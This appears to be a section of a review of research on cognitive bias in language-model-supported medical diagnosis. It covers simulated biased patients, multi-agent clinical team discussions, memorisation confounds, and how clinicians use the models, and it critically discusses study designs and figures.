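In a consultation, biasing information may be spread throughout the conversation. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned the same 1,273 exam questions into conversations. GPT-4o mini played a patient who either described the case neutrally or was convinced of a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever supported it. After three rounds, the model acting as doctor chose one of four answers.

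The convinced patient lowered accuracy by 7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 39 points (GPT-3.5). Zuo and colleagues tested three prompts to counter this. A prompt to look for bias in the patient's statements raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 points across six models but lowered it in two of them. A prompt to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions step by step lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average. The best prompt asked the doctor to consider all relevant medical aspects, without singling out the patient's bias. It improved all six models, by an average of 4.2 points. A convinced patient's story consists largely of true symptoms, so a model can't simply identify the biased sentence and ignore it. Lowering the temperature didn't help, and it made the weakest models worse.

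They then had the original model conduct the conversation and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, make the final decision from the transcript. The table shows accuracy with the convinced patient and how many points lower it was than with the neutral patient.

| Model that talks to the patient | Accuracy, same model decides | Accuracy, o1-mini decides | Loss, same model decides | Loss, o1-mini decides |
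| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

Zuo and colleagues report that this design recovered roughly 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy in five of the six models. Those percentages include gains from o1-mini's better medical knowledge, which also raised accuracy with neutral patients. On average, the loss caused by the patient's conviction fell from 20.3 points to 11.2, so more than half of it remained. For GPT-4o, that loss grew.

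When o1-mini talked to the patient itself, it lost only 2.1 points and reached 85.1%, better than any of the combinations. The researchers suggest that weaker models reinforce the patient's story during the conversation, and that the deciding model then picks it up from the transcript. They argue, however, that using the stronger model throughout would cost more and make the conversation less fluent.

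### Simulated clinical teams

Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, tested discussion between AI agents on real misdiagnoses. They used 15 published case reports whose authors blamed a cognitive bias for the mistake, and one unpublished case from a colleague. In one case, doctors diagnosed heart failure in an older woman who was short of breath, but she had tuberculosis. The clue they missed was her treatment with infliximab for arthritis. GPT-4 Turbo received only the information available before the wrong diagnosis.

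Several instances of the model played a clinical team. One junior doctor made a diagnosis, a second acted as devil's advocate, and a recorder summarised the discussion. Two larger designs added either a specialist or a senior doctor whose task was to point out cognitive biases. Each team discussed each case five times, giving 80 results per design.

| Who diagnosed | First diagnosis correct | Final answer correct |
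| --- | --- | --- |
| Team of three | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 (64%) |
| Team with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Team with a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 (76%) |
| Three human doctors, working alone | 13 of 48 (27%) | 23 of 48 (48%) |

The rise from 0% to 76% overstates the value of discussion. The starting point was low partly because the researchers prompted the first junior doctor to make swift assumptions. The first score also counted only one diagnosis, while the final score counted an answer as correct if either of the team's top two diagnoses was right. The human doctors' score rose from 27% to 48% without any discussion, just because the second figure included their alternative diagnoses. A fairer baseline would be one instance of GPT-4 Turbo that names two diagnoses and isn't prompted to be hasty.

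Every case was also one in which the obvious diagnosis was wrong. The share of right first answers in the formula for accuracy after criticism was zero, so the result measures only how often the team corrected a wrong answer. The same team might change correct answers to wrong ones on ordinary patients, for whom the obvious diagnosis is usually right. The senior doctor's advantage over the specialist is only six results out of 80, which could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that discussing bias by name caused the improvement.

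### Realism and memorised answers

The exam questions are the least realistic of these tests. Schmidgall and colleagues call their own examples somewhat simplistic. *AgentClinic*, which tests models in a simulated clinic where they have to question patients and order tests, describes the earlier bias prompts as quite simple. Case reports record real mistakes, but their writers know which facts turned out to matter and select those.

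Exam questions and case reports are also the test material whose answers are most likely to be in a model's training data. The licensing questions are public, and 11 of Ke and colleagues' 15 published cases appeared before 2023, while GPT-4 Turbo's training data ran to April 2023. A model that has memorised the answer can ignore a misleading hint without weighing the evidence, so memorisation can make it look less biased as well as more knowledgeable.

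The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a test of whether models rely on memorized answers, using 68 medical questions. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 36.8 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 8.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the drop may reflect a tendency to avoid such options rather than reliance on memorized answers. Newly written vignettes, like those of Nadkarni and Omar, avoid the memorization problem until they enter the training data of later models.

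Riaz (2025) had GPT-4 reason about real oncology notes, which makes the study more realistic. It classified the errors in 600 responses to 40 notes, related them to known cognitive biases, and then applied the classification to 822 responses to notes on prostate cancer. Because the study had no matched versions of the notes to compare, it shows which errors resemble biases but not what caused them. It also did not test a remedy.

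### Clinicians who use the model

None of these debiasing tests measured what happens when a clinician works with the debiased model. The physicians answered on their own, as a comparison group. Even a large improvement in a model may not carry over to the people using it. In a randomised trial reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes with or without GPT-4. Access to the model did not improve their diagnoses, although GPT-4 did better alone. Another randomised trial, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, studied how physicians respond to a model's advice, but it used only one vignette and no debiasing technique.

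An editorial by Rodman and Zwaan (2026), summarised in *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models*, argues that clinician and model should be tested together. Vignettes designed to mislead can show that a bias is possible, but not how often it occurs in a clinic or whether it harms anyone. The editorial adds that a biased model might still help if its errors differ from the clinician's. For example, a model's answer may reflect how common a disease is in the whole population, while the clinician knows of an outbreak nearby. Their disagreement could make the clinician reconsider.
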